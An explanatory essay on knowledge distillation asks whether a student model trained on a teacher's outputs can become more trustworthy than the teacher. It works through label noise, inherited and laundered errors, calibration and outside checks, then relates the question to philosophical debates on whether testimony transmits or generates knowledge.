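# Can a student model become more trustworthy than the teacher whose outputs trained it?

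## Teachers, students and what it means to trust a model

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its classical form in 2015. Engineers have mostly used it for compression, in which a large network teaches a small one that needs less computing power but usually performs a little worse. Sometimes the student performs better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on answers from much smaller ones and found that the large models made fewer mistakes than their teachers. This raises the question of on what grounds anyone could trust a student more than its teacher if the teacher supplied every answer the student trained on.

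The question has become practical because so many models now learn from other models. Lu and Liu write in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) that recent commercial language models rely heavily on text written by a teacher model. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and reported that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China (published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). In one project from the review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Three models from two companies helped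 shape the resulting model's answers, and users cannot tell from an answer which contributed what. If any of the selected o1 answers were wrong, the resulting model may repeat the mistakes.

### What a student fits

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually follow. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, often questions paired with the desired answers. The answer attached to a question is its label. Labels can come from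 people, from records of what happened, or from a teacher model.

A student model can learn from the probabilities a teacher assigns to each possible answer, as well as from the teacher's best answer. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, use the example of a picture that a person has labelled "cat". A teacher model might give the same picture a 72% chance of showing a cat, 20% a fox, 6% a dog and 2% a rabbit. The single word is a hard label, and the list of probabilities is a soft label. The soft label also shows that this cat looks much more like a fox than like a rabbit.

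Suppose a student also gives "cat" 72% but swaps the teacher's probabilities for fox and rabbit, giving 2% to fox and 20% to rabbit. Against the hard label, its penalty is the same as that of a student that matches the teacher perfectly, because only the probability of "cat" counts. Against the soft label, the standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum, over all the options, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. This penalty is zero for the perfect match and about 0.41 for the student with the swapped probabilities, so training pushes that student to correct them.

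Developers often combine the two kinds of supervision. In the version that Lu and Liu use for pretraining, the total penalty is (1 − α) times the penalty against real text plus α times the penalty against the teacher, where α ranges from 0 (real text only) to 1 (teacher only). If a student surpasses its teacher when α is below 1, the improvement may come from the real text.

Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes training one student on the full probability lists of more than ten specialist teachers, which was possible because the company owned the teachers. The strongest models are often closed to outsiders, as *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out, so a developer who wants to train a student on one of them usually has to use its written answers as hard labels.

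### Two teachers that are right 80% of the time

Suppose a developer wants a model that can identify leap years. In the Gregorian calendar, every fourth year is a leap year except for century years not divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. The developer writes 1,000 yes-or-no questions, including 200 variously worded questions about century years that are not leap years, such as 1700, 1900 and 2100. A teacher model labels all the questions, and a student model is then trained to find the rule that matches the most labels.

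The first teacher follows the full calendar rule but makes scattered errors, slipping at random on one question in five. The second makes a systematic error by following the simpler rule that every fourth year is a leap year, so it gets all 200 century questions wrong and everything else right. Both score 80%, but only the second teacher's errors have a pattern that a student can learn.

Here is how two candidate rules fare against the labels from each teacher.

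| Rule the student might adopt | How often the rule is really wrong | Disagreement with the randomly slipping teacher | Disagreement with the every-fourth-year teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calendar rule | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Every fourth year | 20% | 32% | 0% |

The third column follows from a short calculation. If a share η of the labels flips at random, a rule with true error rate r disagrees with a label when either the rule or the label is wrong, but not both. The expected disagreement rate is therefore r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η, or η + (1 − 2η)r. As long as η is below one half, this rate rises with r, so a worse rule always has more expected disagreements than a better one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents this as the reason learning still works when labels flip at random. As η approaches one half, the gap between the expected disagreement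 rates of good and bad rules shrinks towards zero, and the student needs more and more examples to tell them apart.

Given enough questions, a student of the first teacher will arrive at the true calendar if it learns a rule instead of memorising the labels. It is then always right, and so agrees with its teacher only 80% of the time. If the teacher's slips are independent, asking it the same question five times and taking the majority answer also raises accuracy, from 80% to about 94%.

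None of this works with the second teacher, which gives the same wrong answer about 1900 every time. The rule that best fits its labels is the wrong rule, and ten thousand more labels from this teacher would only make the student more likely to learn it. The student ends up at 80% and makes the same mistake as its teacher. An error that a student makes because its teacher made it is called an inherited error.

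The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. Diochnos gives an extreme case in which an adversary who can corrupt a fairly modest amount of data leads a learner to a catastrophically bad rule by choosing where the errors fall. Ordinary teachers have no such intent, but their mistakes still follow patterns. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) distinguishes between labelling errors that come from regularly confusing one category with another and errors that depend on the individual case. In medical diagnosis, for example, a difficult image is more likely to get a wrong label. Burns and colleagues put the errors of their small teacher models in the second group and regard them as much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Most real teachers probably fall somewhere between the two leap-year models, and their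 position in that range matters more than their score.

### What "more trustworthy" can mean

A developer who calls a student more trustworthy than its teacher might mean that the student is right more often. Whether that is true always depends on the set of questions. The student of the every-fourth-year teacher scores 80% on the developer's mixture, 100% on ordinary years and zero on the skipped centuries. The average is no use to someone whose work concerns 1900, which is one of those centuries. Similarly, a student can beat its teacher overall and still be worse on the questions a particular user asks.

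Or the developer might mean that the student is better in some respect that a count of right answers leaves out, such as calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Two students might both be right 80% of the time. If one attaches 80% confidence to every answer, its gap is zero. If the other attaches 99%, its gap is 19 percentage points, and people who take its confidence at face value will trust it too much. Calibration alone isn't much use either, since the first student's constant 80% doesn't help anyone pick out its wrong answers. Fang and colleagues warn that a student can come close to its teacher in accuracy while differing substantially in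 calibration. They add that a slightly less accurate teacher with better calibration may be better to learn from.

Burns and colleagues define honesty as a model reporting what it believes to be true, and distinguish it from truthfulness, which requires the report to be true. By this definition, a model can be honest but mistaken, or correct by accident while misreporting what it believes. Robustness means that performance holds up when the inputs differ from those in training.

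There is no reason to expect all these qualities to improve together, and sometimes they don't. In one of Lu and Liu's experiments, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned partly from a teacher with 0.7 billion. Compared with an identical model that had no teacher, it was 0.3% worse at predicting text of the kind it had trained on, 1.6% better at predicting text from other sources, and 0.7% better on a collection of question-answering tests. The differences are small, but whether the teacher helped depends on which measure one cares about.

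Finally, the developer might mean that somebody has good evidence of the improvement. This is easy to overlook because research papers usually present the evidence with the result. Burns and colleagues had the true answers to the test questions, so they could show that their students had overtaken the teachers. They acknowledge that nobody will have such answers for tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate.

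The leap-year example shows how misleading it can be to grade a student against new labels from its teacher, the obvious substitute when true answers are unavailable. The student that has learned the true calendar matches 80% of its own teacher's new labels, while the student that has learned the wrong rule matches 100%. A larger test would measure these scores more precisely but would still favor the student with the wrong rule.

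An outside check, meaning a test that does not depend on the teacher's judgement, would settle the matter. Here a printed calendar will do, and the test can be small. Twenty questions drawn at random from the developer's mixture would expose the flawed student about 99% of the time, since the chance that none of them concerns a skipped century is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or roughly 1%. Outside checks this easy exist for some subjects, such as arithmetic or computer code that can be tested by running it. For many others, they are difficult or nobody has thought of one. Even where good tests exist, Burns and colleagues argue that strong benchmark scores alone cannot justify the degree of trust that high-stakes uses require, and that people also need to understand when and why a training method works.

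### Warrant

A model that answers "no" to every question about leap years is right about 1900, but that is no reason to trust it. Its answer lacks warrant, which is whatever makes an answer deserve trust beyond its happening to be true.

Two things can contribute to an answer's warrant. The first is its reliability, meaning how often the process that produced it gives correct answers to questions of that kind. Reliability is a fact about the model, whether or not anyone knows it. The second is the user's reasons for relying on the answer, such as a record of past successes, a test against true labels, a proof that a checking program has accepted, or knowledge of how the developers trained the model.

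A user can have a reliable model without good reason to trust it, or have apparent reason to trust a model that is unreliable. The student that has learned the true calendar is perfectly reliable on leap years as soon as its training ends, but a user who can compare it only with the teacher's labels has no good reason to prefer it to the teacher, and some apparent reason to think it worse. A user of the flawed student sees perfect agreement with the teacher, and may then consult a second model that also gives 1900 as a leap year. If the second model learned from the same teacher, its agreement adds no evidence, because both answers come from the same mistake. But a user who knows nothing about the training history will treat them as independent. This is a laundered error, an inherited error that looks independently supported because its source is no longer visible.

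Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough for warrant or whether the person relying on an answer must also have reasons for doing so. Meanwhile, users of a model have to act on the reasons they have, which are useful only to the extent that they track the model's actual reliability. Part of a student model's reliability may come from its teacher and part from elsewhere. Asking how much can come from elsewhere is close to asking whether a listener can come to know something from a speaker who does not know it, which philosophers have long asked about human speakers.

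## Does testimony create knowledge or only pass it on?

In philosophy, testimony covers any act by which one person tells another something, from giving evidence in court to nodding. Nick Leonard gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. If Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and tells you so, you can come to know it too. But suppose she says it without knowing it, you believe her, and the bakery really is closed. Philosophers disagree about whether you can then know it even though Gretchen doesn't.

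Hardly anyone would say yes if Gretchen was guessing. In this debate, knowledge is roughly a true belief with enough warrant that its truth is no accident, and a guess supplies no warrant. The philosophers who answer yes are thinking of more unusual cases, in which speakers lack knowledge but their statements are still reliable.

The hearer's belief also has to rest on what the speaker said. The survey article *Testimonial knowledge* gives the example of someone who sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice. A listener may learn this from the sound alone, in which case the knowledge doesn't come from testimony.

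### Two theses and an analogy with memory

The transmission view combines two theses. The necessity thesis is that a hearer knows something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. The sufficiency thesis is that if the speaker knows something and the hearer believes the speaker's testimony, the hearer comes to know it too, provided that the hearer has no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false or badly formed, such as the news that an eyewitness had lost his glasses. It is undefeated if the hearer has no further reason that counters it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare the hearer to someone who can't pay a bar tab and needs a friend with money to settle it.

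Michael Welbourne, Tyler Burge, Robert Audi, David Owens and Timothy Williamson have all defended versions of both theses. Several of them qualify their claims. Williamson, for instance, writes of what happens "in normal circumstances", which makes his thesis harder to refute with a bizarre example. Audi also limits his claim to knowledge, since he thinks testimony can give a hearer justification that the speaker lacks.

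Part of the transmission view's appeal comes from an analogy with memory. You can't know from memory alone that a meeting is on Tuesday if you never knew it before. Memory seems to carry knowledge over time without adding any, and on this view testimony does the same between people. But Jennifer Lackey, the view's leading critic, has argued that memory, like testimony, can generate knowledge. Someone might form a true belief despite misleading evidence against it, and come to know it only later, when that evidence is discredited.

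*Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* gives another argument for the view that testimony only passes knowledge on. It describes an imaginary community whose members are all blind and never learn from one another that blood is red, however much they talk. This is hard to deny. But the community has no visual information at all, so the example does not by itself show that a particular speaker must have *known* the colour of blood before anyone else could learn it.

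The generation view rejects the necessity thesis. Its defenders accept that testimony usually passes on what the speaker knows. To refute the thesis, they need only one genuine case in which a hearer learns something from a speaker who doesn't know it.

### Speakers who lack the knowledge they give

*Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (Lackey, 1999) was an early attack on the necessity thesis. Lackey's most famous case is Creationist Teacher. In its later version, a fourth-grade teacher named Stella believes in creationism on faith. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it, and she thinks a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her.

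Knowing something requires believing it, and Stella doesn't believe what she has just said, so she doesn't know it. But her pupils do seem to know it. They have learned a true and well-supported fact from a careful teacher in an ordinary lesson, and denying that they know it would cast doubt on much of ordinary schooling. If they know it on the basis of her testimony, the necessity thesis is false.

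The main reply is that somebody earlier in the chain still knew. Stella got her lesson from books, which drew on the work of biologists who believe in evolution and know that it happened. Paul Faulkner concedes that the case refutes the thesis as stated, but thinks the thesis should be that a hearer can know something from testimony only if some earlier speaker knew it. On this version, Stella is the source of the children's belief but not of their knowledge.

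Carter and Nickel point out in *On Testimony and Transmission* (2014) that this reply assumes knowledge can travel down a chain past someone who lacks it. Lackey's rival explanation is that the children know because Stella's words are reliable. Both explanations fit the classroom case equally well, so deciding between them requires a chain in which nobody knew.

Peter Graham supplied one with his Fossil case. Mr Jones, another creationist who dutifully teaches evolution, finds a fossil on a school trip, correctly identifies it, and tells the children that the creature lived there millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, since he thinks the earth is much younger. Nobody else has seen the fossil, so if the children come to know this fact about it, they are the first to know it.

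Carter and Nickel worried that a critic could dismiss Mr Jones because he is not a practising scientist. They first tried a creationist researcher, Bella, who digs up fossils proving that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* and shows her report only to Stella. The case faces three objections. Stella could have got the same fact from any textbook, so her sources still include people who knew it. Audi would object that if the children rely on Stella's word alone, they rely on someone who would teach whatever the school required, true or not. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, their knowledge doesn't come purely from testimony. And Sebastian Kletzl has argued that teachers like Stella are reporting what the experts assert, and that the experts do know it.

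Their final version, Grant Scholars, is designed to avoid all this. Three brilliant physicists share a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. A religious foundation funds them without conditions, and each expects to show that the particle doesn't exist. One of them observes it and writes a paper for *Nature*. The other two repeat the experiment, get the same result and recommend publication. Stella, now teaching an elective physics course, chooses to include the discovery, although no textbook contains it yet and no school board has told her to teach it. Neither she nor any of the physicists believes that the particle exists.

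Carter and Nickel's answer to Kletzl is the weakest part of their case. They argue that Stella can't know what she indirectly asserts, because the physicists don't believe their own result. But the physicists did publish it, and Kletzl's argument requires only that Stella know what they asserted. Carter and Nickel's stronger point is that pupils in a science lesson take the teacher to be describing the world, not somebody's opinion of it.

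Burge responded to cases of this kind by placing the knowledge, this time, in the chain as a whole, which he thinks can know something that no single member knows, as can happen with a long proof that nobody fully grasps. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic, and ask what independent reason there is to insist that the knowledge must be somewhere in the chain. A scientific instrument that gives its readings in words can inform its users, and nobody feels obliged to say that the instrument knows anything. Still, Burge has a point, because the physicists had the measurements, the replications and the skill to interpret them, and lacked only the belief.

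In Lackey's Persistent Believer case, by contrast, the speaker believes what she says. A neurosurgeon falsely tells Millicent that implants in her brain have made her vision unreliable. She accepts this but goes on believing her eyes. On her way out, she is the only person to see a badger in a field, and she later tells her friend Bradley about it without mentioning the neurosurgeon. Her eyes were working perfectly, but she has a strong reason to distrust them and no answer to it, so her belief is irrational and falls short of knowledge. Bradley has no such reason and has good grounds to trust her, so he seems to know that there was a badger.

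The chain in this case begins with Millicent, so defenders of the necessity thesis cannot appeal to an earlier speaker who knows. In *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Yu (2026) considers the case the clearest challenge to the claim that the immediate speaker must know, partly because Millicent is sincere and no institution behind her supplies the knowledge.

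Elizabeth Fricker and Faulkner deny that hearers in such cases know. They hold that relying on a speaker involves believing that the speaker knows, and that knowledge can't rest on a false belief. Bradley falsely believes that Millicent knows, so on their view he doesn't know about the badger. Graham and Bachman answer that knowledge sometimes does rest on a falsehood. For example, someone who counts 53 people in a room of 52 can still know that 100 handouts will be enough.

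Audi and Fricker have also argued that a hearer who learns from an unknowing speaker must be treating the speaker's words as a mere sign, as one might predict rain from the behaviour of animals. That can happen, but only if the hearer has noticed the correlation. Graham imagines two hearers with exactly the same thoughts, one listening to a speaker who knows and the other to a speaker who doesn't. If the first is simply taking the speaker's word for it, so is the second, because a difference in the speaker's mind doesn't change what happens in the hearer's.

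Still, something about Bradley's position is uncomfortable. He is better off than Millicent only because she didn't tell him what the neurosurgeon had said. If the neurosurgeon had been right, Bradley would have believed Millicent just as readily and had no hint of the problem. His belief counts as knowledge because her eyes in fact work, which neither of them is in a position to vouch for.

### Speakers who know but cannot pass it on

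The sufficiency thesis has attracted less discussion, but Lackey offers a counterexample to it, Compulsively Trusting, in which Bill is incapable of distrusting Sue. Sue is an excellent witness who has seen an orca and tells him so, and he has no evidence against her. But he would have believed her even with overwhelming evidence that she was lying or that no orcas live in the area. Lackey concludes that Bill doesn't know that Sue saw an orca. Graham and Bachman doubt that the case seriously undermines the thesis, because its defenders never thought that an irrational hearer would gain knowledge from testimony.

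Fred Dretske's wine taster case is harder to dismiss, because nothing is wrong with the hearer. Graham (2000) uses this version in *Transferring Knowledge*. George can infallibly recognise a Médoc by its taste, and he knows that Médocs are Bordeaux wines. He can recognise a Chianti just as well, but he thinks that Tuscany, where Chianti comes from, is in southern Bordeaux. At a dinner where the hosts serve both wines, George drinks a Médoc. The next day he tells his friend Michael that he had a Bordeaux.

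George knows that the wine was a Bordeaux, just as someone can know that Wisconsin is in the United States while wrongly thinking that New Mexico is in Mexico. But he would also have told Michael "Bordeaux" if he had drunk the Chianti. Michael hears only that word and can't tell when George is right and when he is wrong. So Michael's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that George is no better placed than Michael. If we describe George's evidence loosely enough, as the taste of a wine that he classes as Bordeaux, he too could have had that evidence while drinking a Chianti. Graham replies that this description leaves out a detail the example depends on. The two wines taste different to George, and he confuses them only when he says where they come from.

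Coady also suggested that a speaker must be competent as well as knowledgeable. George is competent in the ordinary sense. He might know almost everything about European wine and easily pass as an expert witness. One could define competence more strictly, so that George counts as competent about this wine only if he would not call it a Bordeaux unless it was one. But then, Graham argues, the speaker's knowledge no longer explains how the hearer comes to know.

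Even a perfect speaker may not give a hearer knowledge. Graham imagines a country where the army, planning a coup, bribes or threatens every reporter to write that the president has been assassinated, whether or not he has been. Only Andy refuses, and he sees the assassination and reports it truthfully. Jenny happens to pick up his newspaper, but would have believed any of the others. Graham thinks that she doesn't know the president is dead, but that she would if she only ever trusted Andy's newspaper. Not all philosophers share such intuitions. William Lycan credited the reader with knowledge in the earlier newspaper case on which Graham modelled his.

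Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, use probabilities rather than intuitions about odd cases. Suppose that knowing a claim requires at least 80% confidence in it. A speaker who is 90% confident in a claim tells it to a hearer who had given it a one-in-six chance, or odds of 1 to 5. In their model, the hearer treats the speaker as nine times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The hearer's odds therefore rise to 9 to 5, or about 64%, so the hearer doesn't come to know the claim, even though the speaker knows it and the hearer reasons correctly. The speaker would have to be at least 95% confident to bring this hearer up to the threshold.

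### Information in place of knowledge

Graham explains these failures in terms of information instead of the speaker's knowledge. A signal carries the information that something is true if, in the circumstances, the signal would not have occurred unless it was true. Tracks in the snow carry the information that a quail has passed, but not if local students have been making fake quail tracks. On Graham's account, a hearer knows something from testimony only if the hearer's understanding of what the speaker said carries the information that it is true. If that understanding does carry the information, and the hearer is justified in accepting what was said, the hearer knows it.

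This shows where each failure happens. The taste in George's mouth carries the information that the wine is a Bordeaux, but his statement doesn't, because he would have said the same thing about a Chianti. Andy's article carries the information that the president is dead, but that information is lost when Jenny reads the article, because any of the worthless articles would have given her the same belief.

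A report can carry information in this sense even if the speaker has a poor track record. Graham imagines that the boy who cried wolf one day sees a real wolf and is so frightened that he can only tell the truth. A stranger who hears him can come to know that there is a wolf, even though most of the boy's previous reports were false, because this time he would not have cried "Wolf!" if there had been none. In ordinary life, speakers who know something usually pass on the information along with their knowledge, which is why, according to Graham, the two transmission theses look true.

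Lackey draws a similar lesson but focuses on the speaker's statement. In her Consistent Liar case, a brain operation leaves Bertha with two faults that cancel out. Whenever she sees a deer, for example, she believes it is a horse but lies and says she saw a deer. Nearly everything she says about animals is therefore true, even though nearly all her beliefs about them are false. If her hearers can learn from her, neither her knowledge nor her honesty explains why.

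Graham's account lacks a general theory of which possibilities are relevant. In his example, he stipulates that there was Chianti at George's dinner, so George could really have drunk it. If the hosts had served only Médoc, would Michael have known? Graham acknowledges the gap, and until someone fills it, the account will sometimes give no clear answer.

### What defenders of transmission can keep

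In *What is Transmission?*, Greco (2015) gives up the claim that all knowledge from testimony is transmitted, but argues that transmission is still a distinct phenomenon. A three-year-old can simply believe his mother when she tells him there is milk in the refrigerator, but a personnel director can't simply believe a job applicant who claims to have relevant experience, even if the claim is true and the applicant knows it.

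Greco explains the difference with the idea of an epistemic community, a group of people who cooperate on tasks that require information. Such a group has to bring information in and then share it among its members. It makes sense for the standards to be stricter for bringing information in than for sharing it, much as it is harder to get into a military base than to move about inside. Testimony transmits knowledge when the speaker knows, the hearer believes the speaker, and both meet the standards for sharing information. When testimony brings information in from outside, the hearer has to meet the stricter standards, and Greco then calls the knowledge generated. He uses this word more broadly than Lackey does, since he applies it even to what the interviewer learns from the job applicant, who already knew it.

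He says this leaves room for Lackey's and Graham's examples, but Stella's class fits awkwardly. A lesson is one of his model cases of sharing information, yet Stella has no knowledge to transmit. Her pupils' knowledge would have to count as generated, but children who believe their teacher straight away don't seem to have met the stricter standards of an interviewer or a detective.

Stephen Wright has offered more careful versions of the theses. In one, a listener's belief can amount to *transmitted* knowledge only if some earlier speaker in the chain knew. Jäger and Shackel complain that this is trivial, since nobody can transmit what isn't there. Wright's more substantial proposal concerns justification. Philosophers distinguish having good grounds for a belief from holding the belief on those grounds. Stella has the grounds without the belief. Wright argues that if she speaks on the basis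 of those grounds, they can justify her pupils' belief even though she doesn't hold it herself, and the same goes for the three physicists.

He also considers why a speaker speaks. Suppose the owner of a whale-watching business has seen an orca but says so only because it is good for trade. She knows that it's true, but that knowledge isn't why she says it. A careful sufficiency thesis can exclude cases like hers.

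Wright's proposal has trouble with speakers who have no good grounds for what they say. In an example by Charlie Pelling, Farmer Fred hears a rustle in the bushes that could easily have been an animal, leaps to the conclusion that it is Randy, and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." Fred has no justification to pass on. But Randy is there, and Pelling argues that Randy now knows he is trespassing, because he would be unlikely to hear those words anywhere except on Fred's land.

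### Whose evidence supports the hearer's belief?

Wright's proposal is close to what philosophers call the inheritance view. On this view, a hearer's belief rests on whatever evidence justifies the speaker's belief, even if the hearer doesn't know what that evidence is. In an example from Owens, you prove a theorem and tell me it is true. My belief rests on your proof, although I have never seen it and might not be able to follow it.

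Persistent Believer is a problem for this view, because Millicent's total evidence doesn't justify her belief, so Bradley has no justification to inherit. Leonard raises a separate objection, in which two detectives investigate a theft from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, because two competent detectives agree on it. But if you had inherited their evidence, you would have a strong case against Steph and a strong case against Seth, which together don't support the conclusion that there was only one thief.

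The objection is a good one, and it also bears on agreement. The detectives agree only in what they tell you. If they showed you their files, your confidence that there was a single thief ought to fall, so your justification depends on not having seen the files. Wright now defends a weaker position, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, that a hearer's belief sometimes but not always rests on the speaker's evidence.

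### Does a hearer need reasons to trust?

This doesn't settle what the hearer must contribute. Reductionists, in a tradition that goes back to David Hume, think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately come from testimony. Otherwise, they argue, people would be entitled to believe any anonymous blogger they had no reason to doubt. But hearers often have very little evidence that a speaker is reliable. Three-year-olds haven't checked their parents' record, and a tourist who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about the stranger. Appealing to the reliability of people in general doesn't help if the hearer can check what Alice says only by asking Bill, since Bill's answer is also testimony.

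Non-reductionists follow Thomas Reid in thinking that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, just as we may believe our own eyes. This accounts for the children and the tourist, but it risks permitting gullibility. Lackey imagines someone finding a notebook dropped by aliens. It is written in what appears to be English and contains a report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but also no idea whether aliens tend to write fact, fiction or jokes.

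Lackey therefore requires that the speaker be reliable and that the hearer have enough reason for trust that relying on the speaker is not irrational. Requiring both seems right insofar as a hearer with no reasons would be trusting even a reliable speaker blindly, and a hearer with good reasons could still be fooled by a plausible fraud. How much reason the hearer needs is still disputed.

### New knowledge and knowledge passed through

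The counterexamples to the necessity thesis show different things. In Creationist Teacher, the knowledge existed before the lesson and reached the children through someone who lacked it, so Faulkner's reply succeeds. In Fossil and Grant Scholars, the children and students are the first to know, because they are the first to believe. Their knowledge is new, strictly speaking, but the evidence for it was complete before anyone told them. Likewise, Bradley learns nothing about the badger that Millicent hadn't already seen. These cases count against the claim that a speaker must know, but they aren't evidence that a hearer can end up with better support than everyone earlier in the chain had combined.

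Graham's Judy and Trudy case is more promising in that respect. Susan sees Judy knock over a statue in the library where Judy and her twin, Trudy, both work. Trudy was working nearby and could easily have done it. Susan has never heard of Trudy and would have mistaken her for Judy, so she doesn't know that it was Judy. Bill, who can tell the twins apart, was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash. He phones Susan to ask what happened, and from her answer he comes to know that Judy did it. He needed both Susan's report and his own view of Trudy to know this. Burge could say that the knowledge was spread along the chain, but only if he counts the hearer as part of it.

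The missing support can also come from a bystander. In a case by Sanford Goldberg, Frank empties the milk carton every morning and puts it back in the refrigerator, but this morning he forgot to empty it. His guest Mary sees the carton and tells her son that there is milk. Seeing the carton isn't enough for her to know this, but Frank is in the room and would have corrected her if she had been wrong. Goldberg argues that her son therefore knows there is milk. Frank protects the boy's belief by acting as an outside check on Mary's testimony. Perhaps he protects Mary's belief too, once he has had the chance to object and hasn't, in which case she comes to know at the same moment as her son.

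Jäger and Shackel's model shows most clearly how a hearer can gain knowledge that the speaker lacks. If the threshold for knowledge is still 80%, neither a speaker who is 60% confident nor a hearer who starts at 8 in 11, or about 73%, has knowledge. The speaker's testimony multiplies the hearer's odds of 8 to 3 by 1.5, which makes them 4 to 1, or exactly 80%. If the other conditions for knowledge are met, the hearer now knows something that the speaker doesn't.

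The calculation works only if the hearer's 73% and the speaker's 60% come from separate evidence. If the hearer got to 73% by listening to the same speaker the day before, and the speaker has learned nothing since, the second conversation should leave the hearer at 73%. A hearer who has forgotten where the first impression came from will combine the two figures anyway and arrive at 80%.

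## Is training on a teacher's outputs like believing what one is told?

A model can train on a thousand labels and end up contradicting two hundred of them, as the student does when the leap-year teacher makes random errors. Training on a label is therefore different from believing a statement, since someone who believes a thousand statements believes all of them. This difference holds whether or not models have minds, and it means that some theories of testimony will not fit both testimony and training.

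### What training does with a statement

A person who is told something usually either believes it or doesn't. A training step adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's answer slightly more probable, and the next example may partly undo that adjustment. The student ends up with an estimate of how often the teacher gives each answer to questions of that kind, rather than accepting or rejecting any particular answer.

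Suppose the leap-year student trains with the logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining, and can't memorise individual questions. It gets the lowest average penalty, about 0.50 per question, by giving the right answer a probability of 80%, which is how often the teacher gives it. A probability of 99% would raise the average penalty to about 0.93, because the penalty is so large whenever the teacher is wrong. If the user always takes the student's most probable answer, the student is right every time. But chatbots often draw their answers at random according to the model's probabilities, and then the same student gets one question in five wrong, as its teacher does.

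The student also starts with far more knowledge than a tourist who asks for directions. If the calendar rule appeared in its pretraining data, a few labels may be enough to get the student to apply it. The student is then like the hearer in Jäger and Shackel's model who already has some confidence in a claim. As with that hearer, the student's earlier knowledge has to be separate evidence, not something it learned from the same web page as the teacher.

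Researchers disagree about whether the student believes anything after training. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, and so can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to treating language models as agents at all. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) is more permissive, counting a model as believing a claim if it assigns the claim high confidence.

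In the philosophers' counterexamples, the speaker sometimes doesn't believe what is said, as with the creationist teacher, but the hearer always does. If a student model had no beliefs, it would be unlike the hearer and, strictly speaking, couldn't gain knowledge. Its answers could still be reliable, and anyone with the true answers can measure how reliable they are.

### Nobody stands behind the label

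According to the assurance view, a hearer's justification comes at least partly from the speaker's guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the speaker must intend the hearer to gain a reason for belief by recognising that intention. This view can't describe training, because even if a teacher model could give guarantees, it would give them to the developer who wrote the prompts, and the student would be trained on text addressed to someone else.

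Lackey argues against the assurance view with a case about an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you knowing. She gets no assurance, but if she knows as much about your friend as you do and judges testimony just as well, her belief seems as well supported as yours. If that's right, a student model loses nothing if, like Evelyn, it gets no assurance.

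Most of the recent literature asks whether language models testify to people, but the arguments also apply to a model that teaches another model. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons. They argue that machines can't bear responsibility, so a machine's output gives nobody a reason for belief unless a person takes responsibility for it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion requires the ability to cooperate, which involves a kind of respect for the other person's aims in the conversation. According to Almotahari, we would owe such respect to anything that showed it to us. Since we owe none to present-day language models, Almotahari concludes that they don't have it and can't assert anything.

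Other work is more open to the idea that AI systems can assert or testify. *AI assertion* says that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the people it deals with can sanction it. Models that have only been pretrained fail the first requirement, which suggests that further training could make a difference. Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that the problem lies in the theories, which philosophers built around human speakers. In earlier work with Boaz Miller, Freiman asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way.

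A teacher model's outputs could be reliable even if the stricter authors are right that the model doesn't testify. Almotahari allows that language models may transmit knowledge in some other way, perhaps as a clock does.

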